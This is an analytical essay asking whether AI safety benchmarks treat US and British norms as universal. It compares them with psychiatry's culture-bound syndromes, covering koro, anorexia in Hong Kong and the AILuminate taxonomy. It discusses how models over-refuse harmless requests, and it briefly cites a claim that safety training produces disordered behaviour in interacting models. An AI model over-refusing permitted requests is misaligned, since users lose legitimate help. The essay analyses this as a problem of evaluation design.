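# Whether AI safety evaluations treat Euro-American norms as the default: a comparison with culture-bound syndromes in psychiatry

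## The charge against the psychiatric manual and the question it raises for AI tests

AI safety evaluations are tests that developers and outside researchers run on an AI model to find out whether it behaves harmfully, or what moral and social views its answers express. People around the world use these models, but critics object that the tests mostly reflect the norms of North America and Western Europe. Psychiatry has had a similar argument about its standard reference work, the American manual of mental disorders. In 1997 the psychiatrist and anthropologist Arthur Kleinman charged that about 90% of the manual's categories were bound to the cultures of North America and Western Europe, but that psychiatrists gave the label "culture-bound" only to conditions found elsewhere. Whether the same charge holds against AI tests depends on exactly what it means and on how the manual and the tests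 work.

### The manual and its appendix

The American Psychiatric Association publishes the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). *Culture and Context in Mental Health Diagnosing* (Bredström, 2017) describes the manual as both a guide to diagnosis and a classification of mental disorders. Each disorder has a list of symptoms and a rule for how many a patient must show. For major depressive disorder, the 2013 edition requires five of the listed symptoms within the same two weeks, including depressed mood or a loss of interest or pleasure. Since the third edition, published in 1980, the criteria have mostly left out the causes of disorders. Shared symptom lists let researchers compare how common a disorder is in different countries, but they do not show whether the same symptoms amount to the same disorder in each country.

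Kleinman was writing about the fourth edition, DSM-IV, published in 1994. Its editors added notes on how the main disorders vary between cultures, an outline to help clinicians take a patient's background into account, and an appendix with a glossary of culture-bound syndromes. They defined these syndromes as "locality-specific patterns of aberrant behavior and troubling experience" (quoted in Thornton, *Cross-cultural psychiatry and validity in DSM-5*). Such a pattern might or might not correspond to a diagnosis in the main text.

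Koro, one of the syndromes in that glossary, is an extreme fear that the genitals are retracting into the body and that death will follow. According to *Cultural Expressions of Koro Syndrome*, the name comes from a Malay word for tortoise, which draws in its head. Most reports are from Southeast Asia, although that paper describes patients in north India.

The glossary's omissions matter as much as its entries. DSM-IV's editors acknowledged that some researchers regarded anorexia nervosa as a culture-bound syndrome of industrialised countries. Bredström points out that they still left it out of the glossary, which includes koro, and did not present it as culture-bound in the main text either.

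The placement matters because the main text aims to describe real disorders that exist everywhere. The philosopher Thornton, who examines the successor list in the 2013 edition, raises the possibility that such an appendix has a lower standing and merely records the mistakes other cultures make about their own distress. If so, the manual would classify a Western patient's condition as an illness but a Malay patient's only as a belief about an illness.

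### How a safety benchmark turns an answer into a score

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts and scoring rules for measuring whether an AI model behaves harmfully. Its makers write prompts for each category in a hazard taxonomy, which is a list of types of harm such as violence, fraud or breaches of privacy.

Suppose one category is underage drinking, and in the prompt a nineteen-year-old asks for a rum punch recipe for a birthday party. The tester sends the prompt to the model and records the response. A judge, who can be a person (usually called a rater) or another AI model, then uses a written rule to mark the response safe or unsafe. The rule might be that the model must not help anyone under 21 to drink alcohol. The score is typically the share of responses marked unsafe, so 30 unsafe responses to 1,000 prompts give a score of 3%.

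Refusing the rum punch request earns a model the mark "safe", which seems fair in the United States, where the drinking age is 21. But a nineteen-year-old can legally buy rum in Britain, so the same response there would be an over-refusal, a refusal of a harmless request. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a benchmark that counts only unsafe responses, so testers often add harmless prompts and count refusals of those separately.

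In this procedure, somebody's norms guide the choice of categories, the wording of the prompts and the rule the judge applies. A human rater also brings a personal sense of what is harmful.

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, shows how little time and equipment the whole procedure now requires. Gaikwad took 100 prompts from HarmBench, an established safety benchmark, and used a translation model to produce versions in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A small open model from Meta answered the English and translated prompts, and another Meta model marked each answer safe or unsafe. The run took about two hours on one consumer computer. Gaikwad acknowledges that no Yoruba speaker checked the marks on the Yoruba answers, so their accuracy depends on how well the judging model can assess Yoruba text.

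*ScopeBench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models know whom a norm applies to, and marks responses as appropriate, evasive or harmful. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote the test statements from norms that people had collected and labelled, and then also judged the responses. Any gap in its knowledge of a culture could therefore affect both the statements and the marks.

A value evaluation instead compares a model's stated moral or social judgements with those of people, and it usually has no right answer fixed in advance. The tester asks the model a question from an opinion survey, often many times, and compares the answers with the survey results. For example, 70% of people in country A and 20% in country B might agree that grown children should live with their parents until they marry. If the model agrees in 25 of 100 runs, it is 45 percentage points from country A and 5 from country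 B, so the tester reports that its views are closer to B's.

*Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) makes a similar comparison for norms about showing emotion, using people from the United States, Mexico and Chile as the yardstick. It acknowledges that each country contains large differences of class, region and generation. *'Too much alignment; not enough culture'* (2025) argues more broadly that test designers use nationality, ethnicity or language as a stand-in for culture, and should justify that choice before they build a test on it.

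### The charge as an argument

Carried over from the manual to AI, the charge runs as follows.

1. The origin claim: the norms in standard safety evaluations come mainly from Euro-American sources, that is, from North America and Western Europe.
2. The labelling claim: those norms pass as general, while norms from other places carry a local label.
3. The measurement claim: the evaluations therefore give wrong results for people elsewhere.

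The conclusion is that AI safety evaluations share the manual's fault. Kleinman's 1997 charge corresponds to the origin and labelling claims. The measurement claim is closer to what Kleinman had earlier called the category fallacy, the assumption that a form of illness found in one culture must apply in another. Someone could accept that the makers of AI tests label norms as unfairly as the manual's editors labelled syndromes and still deny that the test scores are wrong.

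Critics have made each of the three claims in some form. On origins, Gaikwad writes that the choice of harms in today's benchmarks reflects the English language, US and UK law, and Western institutional assumptions. On labelling, Liang and colleagues object that safety benchmarks apply one global judgement of harm whatever the user's culture, and *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), which proposes a benchmark grounded in local norms, makes much the same objection. These objections cover only half of the labelling claim, because Kleinman also complained that psychiatrists marked other people's conditions as local. The use of a single global standard does not show that anyone in AI does the equivalent.

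*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) estimates that raters from too few cultures would probably misclassify as safe about a tenth of the items studied.

The origin claim can be true while the other two are false. For example, a team in California might have American law in mind when it writes a prompt that asks for help selling fake malaria pills. If the team states in its documentation that the rules follow American law, it has not presented them as general. And if raters in Lagos, Lima and Jakarta would mark every response as the Californians did, the score is correct in those cities too. The origin of a norm is only a reason to check whether it holds elsewhere.

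The check would fail on the rum punch item. If the judge's rule mentions only "underage" drinkers but, without saying so, covers anyone under 21, the benchmark treats an American norm as a general one and gives the wrong mark for Britain. It could also err in the other direction by counting a thirty-year-old's request for the same recipe as harmless, even when it comes from a country that bans alcohol.

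The more such items a benchmark contains, the more they can distort its score. Suppose that 12 of the 30 unsafe marks in the earlier example depended on the American age limit, and that a British judge agreed with all the other marks. The score for Britain would then be 1.8% instead of 3%. If only one mark depended on the age limit, the British score would be 2.9%, even if the benchmark had been developed entirely in the United States.

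Missing categories are harder to correct for. Gaikwad argues that a harm the developers left off the list never reaches the judge, and that even a very thorough search of the listed harms will not find it. Replacing an American judge with a British or Nigerian one does not help, since the new judge sees the same prompts.

### Who objects to a Western default

The general complaint is common, and some policy researchers make it. In February 2025 the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, began a series of commentaries on AI safety from the standpoint of the "Global Majority", meaning the peoples of Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, the Middle East, Oceania and much of Asia. *A new writing series* (Okolo, 2025), which introduced the commentaries, argues that the dominant discussion of AI safety rests on a Western framework and that technical benchmarks contain Western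 assumptions about safety and capability.

Okolo's examples fit the second half of that argument better than the first. They include MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Okolo criticises TruthfulQA and SuperGLUE for relying on knowledge of American law, politics and culture. This is a reason to suspect that hazard taxonomies have a similar origin, but none of the three tests has one.

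Okolo also objects that the field attends to speculative existential risks at the expense of present harms. This objection is about priorities, and the field could address it without changing the norms in any existing benchmark. Okolo adds that AI also disproportionately harms Black, Indigenous, disabled and poor people in rich Western countries. This makes it harder to treat Euro-American norms as one block, since some of the people whom the tests serve badly may live in the countries where developers wrote them.

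Academic critics have looked for parallels in other disciplines. Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, argues that aligning AI with "human" values often means aligning it with Western ones, and likens the field to anthropology around 1920, when scholars confidently imposed their own categories on other peoples. Fukui (2026), a psychiatrist in Japan, comes closest to a parallel with psychiatry. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* argues that safety training itself produces disordered behaviour in groups of interacting models, and that tests in a single language miss it. Fukui compares this to harm caused by medical treatment, not to the way psychiatry classifies disorders. Nobody appears to have published a comparison between AI safety evaluations and culture-bound syndromes.

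Gaikwad offers two medical parallels. From 1977 to 1993, the US drug regulator kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials, so doctors knew less about how medicines affected them. Manufacturers of pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood, calibrated the devices mostly on light-skinned people. Researchers later found that the devices read dangerously low oxygen as normal nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

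The oximeter is an easier case than the DSM because blood contains a definite amount of oxygen whatever the patient's skin colour, and a doctor can check the device against a blood sample. Kleinman worried that a diagnosis might not correspond to anything in another culture, which a blood test can't determine.

It is even less clear how to check a verdict about harm. Liang and colleagues class the ban on torture as universal and cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. By their definition, no cultural context exempts anyone from a universal norm, so a survey showing that most people in some country approved of torture would not be a reason to relabel the ban. By contrast, most of what a judge needs to know about the drinking age depends on local law. Anyone who says that a benchmark gives wrong results for a population therefore needs an account of which moral judgements depend on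 local law or opinion, and a theory of diagnosis does not provide one.

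## What the psychiatric critique claimed and how well it held

Kleinman described the category fallacy in 1977 and criticized the label "culture-bound" in 1997. The 1997 criticism is roughly right about the labels, but its figure of 90% looks like an estimate. The 1977 objection has held up better, although its best-documented case, anorexia nervosa, suggests that a diagnosis can be valid across cultures even when one of its criteria is not.

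### The category fallacy

Kleinman (1977), in *Depression, somatization and the "new cross-cultural psychiatry"*, criticised international surveys of mental illness, such as those of the World Health Organization. In such a survey, researchers turn a definition of depression into interview questions, translate them and count the people in each country who meet the definition. According to *On Kleinman’s Category Fallacy*, a short summary of the argument, Kleinman accepted that depression exists in many cultures. He objected that Western psychiatrists had defined it narrowly to get a uniform group of patients, and that their definition left out most forms of depression even in the West. Researchers who apply that definition elsewhere will find the cases that match and systematically miss the rest.

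The mistake is easier to see in reverse. Thornton discusses *khyal cap*, or "wind attacks", a condition found among Cambodians in Cambodia and the United States. Sufferers feel dizzy and short of breath, their hearts pound, and they fear that a windlike substance is rising through the body and may suffocate them. If Cambodian psychiatrists had written the world's diagnostic manual and made the fear of rising wind a required symptom of panic disorder, a survey in Ohio would find almost no cases. An American with the same pounding heart would not count because he feared a heart attack instead of rising wind.

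Neither a perfect translation of the question about wind nor better training would help the team in Ohio. The interviewers might agree every time that the American lacks the symptom, which would make their survey reliable, but its validity depends on whether the definition picks out the illness in that population. Kleinman (1987), in *Anthropology and psychiatry*, asked researchers to give cross-cultural validity the same attention as reliability. The fallacy is to apply a diagnosis without checking validity, so a researcher who tests a Western diagnosis in Ghana and finds that it works there has not committed the fallacy.

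In a review of research on depression across cultures, Jenkins, Kleinman and Good argue that the 1987 revision of the DSM took a Western division between mind and body for granted when it defined depression as a disorder of mood with bodily symptoms attached. DSM-IV kept the division. Aggarwal (2013) describes in *From DSM-IV to DSM-5* how the DSM-IV editors put depression, anxiety and disorders with mainly bodily complaints into separate groups, then noted that the boundaries might blur in some cultures.

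*Cultural Variations in the Clinical Presentation of Depression and Anxiety* (Kirmayer, 2001) reports that bodily symptoms of distress are common everywhere. Many critics of Western psychiatry had long assumed, without checking, that people outside the West tend to express distress through the body while Westerners express it as emotion. If bodily symptoms are common everywhere, a definition centred on mood may serve many Western patients badly too, which fits Kleinman's remark that the category was too narrow even in the West.

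### Where the 90% comes from

The figure appears in "Triumph or Pyrrhic Victory? The Inclusion of Culture in DSM-IV", which Kleinman published in the *Harvard Review of Psychiatry* in 1997. The two-page article is too short to go through the manual's hundreds of categories one by one, so the number is best treated as an expert's estimate. Its accuracy depends on what "bound to" North America and Western Europe means.

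It could mean that the evidence for the categories came from there. Aggarwal gives some support for this, citing the British psychiatrist and anthropologist Roland Littlewood, who pointed out in 1992 that most of the manual's data on the frequency and symptoms of disorders came from the United States. Members of the group that advised DSM-IV's editors on culture added that the people in these studies were largely white, upper or middle class, and had the means to join long-running university studies. When ethnographic work challenged an established disorder, the editors' side tended to dismiss it as anecdotal. In this sense the share of bound categories may well be around 90% or higher, although the evidence points only to the United States and offers little on Western Europe.

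If "bound" means that the conditions exist only in North America and Western Europe, 90% is far too high. Kirmayer writes that surveys in many countries have confirmed that major depression and anxiety disorders occur around the world. Kleinman's objection applies to these surveys too, since they can miss people whose distress takes another form. But they show that the listed symptoms occur together in many societies, not only Western ones.

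Even the weaker meaning worried psychiatrists outside the United States, because the manual had become an international textbook. Publishers had brought out the third edition in 13 languages by the early 1990s, and Aggarwal found translations of DSM-IV in 17 languages. Nobody had shown that the translated criteria were valid for Korean or Turkish patients, for example.

### What the appendix listed

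DSM-IV's glossary of culture-bound syndromes had more than twenty entries. The manual distinguished these syndromes from the main disorders by where they occur. It said that cases matching the main categories "can be found throughout the world", although culture often affects their symptoms and course, while culture-bound syndromes are generally limited to particular societies or regions. It also called the culture-bound syndromes "folk" categories, but did not use that word for the diagnoses of American psychiatrists.

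Most entries match Kleinman's description of conditions from outside Euro-American society, such as amok in Southeast Asia, *dhat* (which involves anxiety about losing semen) in India, and *taijin kyofusho* (a fear of dealing with other people) in Japan. But some come from the United States. Doctors have reported "falling-out," a sudden collapse, in the American South and the Caribbean. The editors attributed "spell," a trance, to both Black and white southerners. Other entries concern Latinos in the United States and Native Americans.

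*Bouffée délirante*, a sudden outburst of agitation and confusion, is an established diagnosis in France and other French-speaking countries, but DSM-IV's entry located it in West Africa and Haiti. The editors took a diagnosis from French psychiatry and listed it as a peculiarity of Africans and Haitians. So although its French name makes it look like a European exception, its inclusion supports Kleinman's complaint more than it weakens it.

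The real exceptions suggest that he drew the line in slightly the wrong place. The appendix mostly separated the white, middle-class Americans whom researchers had studied from other people, some of whom lived a few hours' drive away, rather than the West from everyone else. White southerners who fall into trances are the clearest case that fits neither description.

The editors also applied their own geographical test inconsistently, as Bredström shows with anorexia nervosa. Littlewood made the same complaint, pointing out that the manual treated anorexia and bulimia as universal. By contrast, the editors put *shenjing shuairuo*, a Chinese diagnosis meaning "weakness of the nervous system", in the appendix's glossary. When Kleinman studied patients with this diagnosis in China in the early 1980s, he found that 87% also met the manual's criteria for major depression. This overlap does not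 prove that the two are the same illness, but it does show that the editors could put a condition largely continuous with a worldwide disorder in the appendix while keeping anorexia, whose claim to be worldwide was doubtful, in the main text.

Researchers have since applied the label "culture-bound" to a condition found in Western Europe. Sallin, Lagercrantz and colleagues (2016), in *Resignation Syndrome*, describe children in Sweden who stop speaking, eating and moving, sometimes for years, and who survive only through tube feeding. A national count found 424 cases between January 2003 and April 2005, probably an overestimate, and the researchers knew of none in any other country. They argue that shared beliefs and expectations produce the symptoms, and that this explains why the condition is so local. But the patients were all refugees, many from the former Soviet Union and Yugoslavia,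 so the label was still being applied to newcomers.

### What the advisers asked for

The glossary was part of a larger set of proposals from an independent group of experts on culture and diagnosis, which the US National Institute of Mental Health had sponsored to advise DSM-IV's editors. *The place of culture in DSM-IV* (Mezzich, Kirmayer and colleagues, 1999) compared what the group proposed with what the editors printed. Kleinman co-wrote the paper, so it is an account by people who had wanted the manual to include more of the proposals.

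The editors accepted the glossary, the notes on individual disorders, the outline for clinicians and a statement on culture in the introduction. They gave little space, in marginal positions, to proposals that questioned whether the classification was universal or that asked clinicians to understand illness in its social context. Aggarwal reports that, among other changes, the editors left definitions of culture and ethnicity out of the introduction, simplified the notes on individual disorders, and put the outline and glossary in the last appendix. They printed no statement that culture had shaped DSM-IV itself.

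Acceptance of the group's suggestions varied a good deal by topic. In *Personality disorders and culture in DSM-IV*, Alarcon found that 27.5% of the group's suggestions on personality disorders reached the final version, but the share was 51% for the passages on the ten specific types. Advisers could often add a remark on culture to the description of a disorder, but they found it harder to change the criteria or the framework. Aggarwal notes, for example, that the criteria for dissociative disorders took no account of trance and possession as cultural forms of dissociation, although the glossary had an entry for trances.

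The manual's editors printed information about how culture affects other people's illnesses but left out a proposed acknowledgement that it had also affected their own categories. This omission is stronger evidence for Kleinman's 1997 complaint than the 90% figure because it doesn't depend on an estimate.

Some researchers nonetheless saw the glossary as an advance. Peter Guarnaccia and Lloyd Rogler, whom Thornton quotes, argued in 1999 that immigrants bring their own patterns and ideas of mental illness, and that psychiatrists should study these syndromes on their own terms before fitting them into existing diagnoses. Earlier editions of the manual had no such list. After 1994, a doctor in New York whose patient described an *ataque de nervios*, or attack of nerves, could look it up. Mezzich and colleagues also called the new material a step forward. The glossary helped patients whose conditions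 had been missing from the manual, but it does not answer Kleinman's complaint about which conditions the editors had left off the list.

### Self-starvation in Hong Kong

Anorexia nervosa is the best test of the category fallacy because researchers can trace a single criterion from the patients who inspired it to patients it did not fit. The modern diagnosis descends from cases that the doctors William Gull in England and Charles Lasègue in France published in 1873. *Contemporary reflections on William Gull's case studies of anorexia nervosa* points out that neither doctor mentioned a fear of gaining weight.

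Fear of fatness became central about ninety years later. Gutiérrez and Carrera (2021), in *Severe and Enduring Anorexia Nervosa*, trace the change largely to the psychoanalyst Hilde Bruch. In the 1960s Bruch described three features of the illness: a distorted body image, misreading of bodily signals such as hunger, and a paralysing sense of ineffectiveness. Bruch based this description on 12 patients. After seeing more, Bruch classed 30 as typical and set apart 13 who refused food because of other psychological conflicts. Psychiatrists widely adopted the distinction, and in 1980 the manual's third edition included a distorted body image and a fear of fatness in its criteria. Patients without them went into a leftover category, "atypical eating disorder".

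In a Hong Kong study, most patients fell into the leftover category. Lee, Ho and Hsu (1993), in *Fat phobic and non-fat phobic anorexia nervosa*, studied 70 Chinese patients, 41 of whom showed no fear of fatness at any point in their illness. In most other ways, the 70 resembled Western patients. When asked why they did not eat, patients without this fear said that they felt bloated, had no appetite, or simply ate less. They had been thinner before they fell ill than the patients who feared fatness, and they were less likely to binge.

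The criterion therefore made 59% of the 70 patients atypical. A survey team that counted only typical cases would have found 29 of them, and might have reported that anorexia was less than half as common as it really was. It would also have found that every anorexic patient in Hong Kong feared fatness, as the Western textbooks described. This would look like independent support for the criterion, but only because the team had excluded everyone who lacked the symptom.

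The criterion also affected treatment. Leung and Lee (1997), in *The variable presentation and early recognition of anorexia nervosa in Hong Kong*, warned that patients who complained of stomach problems often went to other doctors and had extensive tests before anyone referred them to a psychiatrist, by which time some were at an advanced stage of the illness. Their report describes only two patients, so it shows how a delay can happen but not how often it does.

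Many psychiatrists thought instead that the patients feared fatness and denied it. People with anorexia do sometimes hide their reasons, and Gutiérrez and Carrera mention a patient of Bruch's who admitted at the end of treatment to having done so. They also describe a report from a Toronto hospital, where women of Chinese or Indian origin joined group therapy with mostly North American patients. Within two months, the women gradually gave up their original reasons for not eating and came to fear fatness. Gutiérrez and Carrera think it more likely that the women learned this fear from the group than that therapy brought out a fear they already had.

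The older cases partly support the critique. For nearly a century before Bruch, Western doctors recorded the same stomach complaints that Lee and colleagues heard in Hong Kong, but rarely a fear of fatness. However, the researcher Tilmann Habermas found the fear in six nineteenth-century case reports, almost all by French doctors, and argued that doctors elsewhere had missed it because nobody had told them to look for it. But doctors who have been told to look for a symptom may also find it too easily.

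### How Western the fear of fatness is

Western and Asian patients differ less sharply than the Hong Kong figures suggest. *Overcoming limitations of self-report* states that 15–20% of all anorexia patients report no fear of fatness, and Gutiérrez and Carrera give about 20% for patients in Western countries. They add that in Japan, patients who fear fatness outnumber those who do not. DSM-IV's criterion therefore misdescribed a minority of Western patients too, and it was a poor fit for Hong Kong in particular rather than for Asia as a whole.

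The diagnosis of anorexia has also come to fit Hong Kong better over time. Pike and Dunne (2015), in *The rise of eating disorders in Asia*, report that cases without the fear of fatness have steadily declined there and that patients now resemble those in the West much more closely. One popular explanation is that the diagnosis spread. According to Discover's *Crazy Like Us*, the journalist Ethan Watters argued that a girl's death from self-starvation in 1994, and the press coverage of anorexia that followed, taught people in Hong Kong a new way to express distress. Pike and Dunne put more weight on industrialisation and urbanisation, which changed diets, families and the position of women. Eating disorders appeared first in Japan, then in Hong Kong, Singapore, Taiwan and South Korea, and later in poorer countries, roughly in the order their economies grew.

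Pike and Dunne conclude that eating disorders are "culture-reactive", not culture-bound. In Fiji, for example, most people admired larger bodies before the mid-1990s, and doctors had documented only one case of an eating disorder. After television arrived later in the decade, disturbed eating rose sharply among young ethnic Fijian women. Fiji was also beginning to industrialise at about the same time, so television may not explain the whole increase.

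The strongest evidence that anorexia is the same illness in Hong Kong as in the West is how patients fared later, because studies select patients by their symptoms and not by whether they die or recover. *The Intermediate-Term Outcome of Chinese Patients With Anorexia Nervosa in Hong Kong* (2003) followed 88 patients, 25 of whom had no fear of fatness. Three had died, about ten times as many as expected for their age and sex. Of the 76 patients the researchers could fully assess, 62% had a good outcome and 5% a poor one. These results closely resembled those of Western studies, which the researchers took as substantial support for the validity of the diagnosis.

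They also found that bulimia nervosa, in which people binge and then try to undo the effects, was more common among patients who had feared fatness. Of the patients they traced, 15 of the 59 who had feared fatness had developed it, compared with 1 of the 21 who had not. The fear also predicted a worse outcome after the researchers allowed for other factors. The smaller group is too small for a precise comparison, and all the patients came from one university clinic. Still, it seems that a local symptom can seriously affect the course of an illness.

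Lee and colleagues had already concluded in 1993 that anorexia was not strictly a Western culture-bound syndrome, because self-starvation without the fear of fatness had no features peculiar to any culture. They thought anorexia might come to involve that fear as Hong Kong became more Westernised, and it did. On this evidence, DSM-IV correctly kept anorexia in the main text but should not have made the fear of fatness a requirement. DSM-5 has since dropped the requirement (Korn, Vocks and colleagues, 2020, *Fat-Phobic and Non-Fat-Phobic Anorexia Nervosa*).

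### Core and local form

The conclusion about anorexia relies on a distinction between the core of an illness, which is the same everywhere, and its local form. Psychiatrists call these the pathogenic and pathoplastic factors, terms that Thornton traces to the German psychiatrist Karl Birnbaum in 1923. In anorexia, the core would be persistent self-starvation, and fear of fatness or complaints of bloating would be local forms. Thornton compares this model with two simpler ones, one that keeps only the core and one that keeps only the local form.

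If mental illnesses have only a universal core, they differ between places in no important way beyond how often they occur and what people call them. A newly described syndrome is then either a known disorder under another name or a mistake. Many psychiatrists would accept this view of dementia. It fits anorexia in Hong Kong less well, because patients who feared fatness later had different problems from those who did not.

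If illnesses have only local forms, with no universal core, different ways of life produce different illnesses that need not have anything in common. Thornton's example is the psychologist Louis Sass's account of schizophrenia, which connects it with modernism, the intellectual and artistic movement. On a simplified version of this account, there would have been no schizophrenia without modernism. Every diagnosis would then risk the category fallacy, because no illness could be assumed to exist outside the culture where doctors first described it. Thornton thinks that Kleinman and Littlewood implicitly favoured this purely local model, but Kleinman's 1977 objection does not depend on it. A diagnosis can have a universal core and still fail in another country because psychiatrists mistook a local form for part of that core.

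The combined model is the most natural reading of the Hong Kong evidence, but it is easy to misuse. Researchers have to decide which symptoms belong to the core, and if they have studied only one population, everything common in that population will look essential. To learn from her own patients that the fear of fatness was not essential, Bruch would have had to take the exceptions more seriously. In 1987 Kleinman raised a related worry, that the model leads researchers to exaggerate the biological side of an illness and blur the cultural side. Littlewood observed that psychiatrists often treated the illnesses of Europeans and Americans as the pure form and those of other peoples as poor imitations.

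Thornton uses these models to ask whether the appendix has to be read as a list of other peoples' mistakes. Instead, the appendix and the main text might both aim to describe real, universal illnesses, or both describe illnesses that are real only within a culture.

Treating both lists as universal fails to explain why there are two. Treating both as local gives them equal standing, but it makes schizophrenia and dementia local too, which few psychiatrists would accept. The claim that every diagnosis is true only for some culture also raises a logical difficulty, since it is unclear for whom the claim itself is true. The remaining reading, that only the main list is universal, is unflattering, but *khyal cap* shows why it is hard to avoid. Panic disorder is a related condition in the main text. The Cambodian explanation involves a wind that flows alongside the blood, and physiologists know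 of no such wind. A psychiatrist can respect the patient's distress and describe the belief accurately, but cannot accept both the Cambodian account of the body and the one on which the rest of the manual depends. Thornton concludes that none of the three models removes this conflict.

*Khyal cap* is an unusually hard case because a false theory of the body is part of how people define it. A patient in Hong Kong who stops eating because of bloating need not believe anything false. Gutiérrez and Carrera cite research in which up to 16% of anorexia patients had stomach ulcers. For such conditions, psychiatrists can ask whether a particular symptom belongs in the definition without having to choose between two accounts of the body. Thornton mentions that some diagnoses could be moved from the main text to the appendix, and suggests anorexia as a candidate. The Hong Kong studies suggest a smaller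 correction, which would keep the diagnosis in the main text and treat the fear of fatness as one of the forms it can take.

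## Where the norms in safety evaluations come from

The claim about origins is the easiest of the three to check, because benchmark makers usually publish their rules and describe how they wrote them. It is largely true of the leading English-language benchmarks, though "Euro-American" is a little too broad, since their norms come mainly from the United States and Britain, and often from American companies' usage policies. It is harder to say how much this matters, because a description written in one place can also fit people elsewhere. Doctors in London and Paris wrote the first modern accounts of anorexia nervosa, and patients in Hong Kong had it too.

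### The dominance of English

Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, reviewed nearly 300 papers from the 2020 to 2024 conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly society for research on language technology. They selected papers with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract, discarded the 28% that were about something else, and recorded which languages the remaining papers studied. English appeared almost ten times as often as Chinese, the next most common language. English-only papers outnumbered all others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. The imbalance across the whole field may be larger, because the reviewers chose these conferences for their variety of languages.

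Datasets show the same pattern. Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, cite an earlier survey in which 78.5% of safety datasets were only in English. Their own review covered 43 papers on multilingual safety, whose datasets included 111 languages. Chinese appeared in 22 datasets and French in 19, but Burmese, Nyanja and Tagalog in only one each. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, reports in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages.

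Language is only a rough guide to whose norms a benchmark contains, though, so one has to look at its rules. Many Nigerians write to chatbots in English, and a Yoruba translation of an American benchmark still tests for American norms. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that many studies ran an existing benchmark through machine translation. Governments outside the West have reused benchmarks too. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes a joint exercise, led by Singapore and Japan, in which experts took questions from three existing benchmarks and prepared versions in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu.

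### From a list of harms to a trained judge

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium of industry and academic researchers, is unusually well documented. In *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) presented a trial version that covered a single situation, an adult chatting to a general-purpose assistant in English. They gave its cultural and geographic context as Western Europe and North America, the two regions Kleinman named. DSM-IV's editors printed no such statement about their manual.

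A small group of the authors drew up most of the hazard taxonomy over ten weeks. They took comments at weekly meetings, interviewed 12 experts from civil society and reviewed more than 25 existing taxonomies. Nearly all the outside organisations they thank are British, including the media regulator Ofcom and the Human Trafficking Foundation.

The group wanted the categories to follow international norms. A harm could qualify if it was widely recognized internationally as a crime, and the group cited the Model Codes for Post-Conflict Criminal Justice as a guide. These are draft laws for countries rebuilding their courts after a war. An American institute and an Irish one led the drafting, with help from United Nations agencies and lawyers from many countries. Vidgen and colleagues add that the claim that the categories apply across cultures "needs to be tested".

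Some national norms still entered the taxonomy. It listed prostitution among sex-related crimes, although prostitution is legal in Germany and the Netherlands. This norm is narrower than "Western", since it fits most of the United States but not much of Western Europe. The next version omits prostitution from its examples of sex-related crimes.

The hate category covers attacks on people because of "protected" characteristics such as race, religion or sexual orientation. To choose these characteristics, the group drew on anti-discrimination law in the United States, California and Britain. A group that started from India's constitution would have listed caste, which the American federal list of characteristics protected at work does not name. The taxonomy's list is only a set of examples, so it does not exclude caste, but the people who apply the rule have to decide whether caste belongs.

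The full benchmark followed a year later. In *AILuminate*, Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) describe a standard with 12 hazard categories that treats all countries alike and is meant as a baseline "for all models in all regions". In the limitations section, they add that a global, multilingual team wrote the prompts and guidelines in American English and "in alignment with US cultural norms". They also regret not holding a public consultation, which is common practice for global policies. They therefore concede the origin claim, at least for the United States, yet they dropped the trial version's geographical limit.

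MLCommons now publishes AILuminate results for French as well as English. Its website lists Chinese as covered in one place and as still in development in another, and MLCommons' *AILuminate Multimodal* describes the Chinese tests as "limited". A Hindi version is in development.

Three outside suppliers wrote the main prompts, 24,000 of them in English. For the other languages, suppliers could write prompts in English and translate them, partly by machine. MLCommons knew that these suppliers had only a lay understanding of Hindi-speaking culture, so it asked an Indian organisation, Tattle Civic Tech, to write 1,000 Hindi prompts on hate and 1,000 on sex-related crimes. Tattle wrote them with social workers, psychologists and journalists. These prompts are a likely place to find any caste insults in the material.

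MLCommons hired two companies to mark a sample of model responses. Three raters marked each response, and the majority decided. Their instructions told them to apply the written policy whatever they personally believed, so hiring more raters in Delhi would change the marks less than one might expect. But to apply the policy on hate, raters must still decide what counts as a "sensitive" characteristic and what demeans people who have it. If a model repeats an insult against Dalits, the people at the bottom of the caste order, and only one of the three raters recognises it, the response counts as harmless.

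MLCommons then used the marked responses to train the judge, a group of AI models whose verdicts the system combines. The candidates included safety filters from Meta, Nvidia and Google, and models from the French company Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere. MLCommons keeps the final selection secret so that developers cannot tune their models to it. Whatever the selection, the training data would contain the majority's verdict on the Dalit insult, and the judge would learn to treat similar insults as harmless. This can happen without anyone deciding that caste is unimportant, because gaps in one step carry over to the next.

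### The role of company policies

MLCommons built its categories partly from law, but other benchmarks rely more on the rules AI companies set for their users. In *AIR-Bench 2024*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) traced the categories of three well-known benchmarks and checked them against a longer list of 45 risks drawn from government rules and company policies.

| Benchmark | Where its categories come from | Number of the 45 risks covered |
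|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI | Policies of OpenAI and Meta | 23 |
| HarmBench | Four companies' policies and research on misuse | 12 |
| SALAD-Bench | A research taxonomy and the policies of OpenAI and Meta | 32 |

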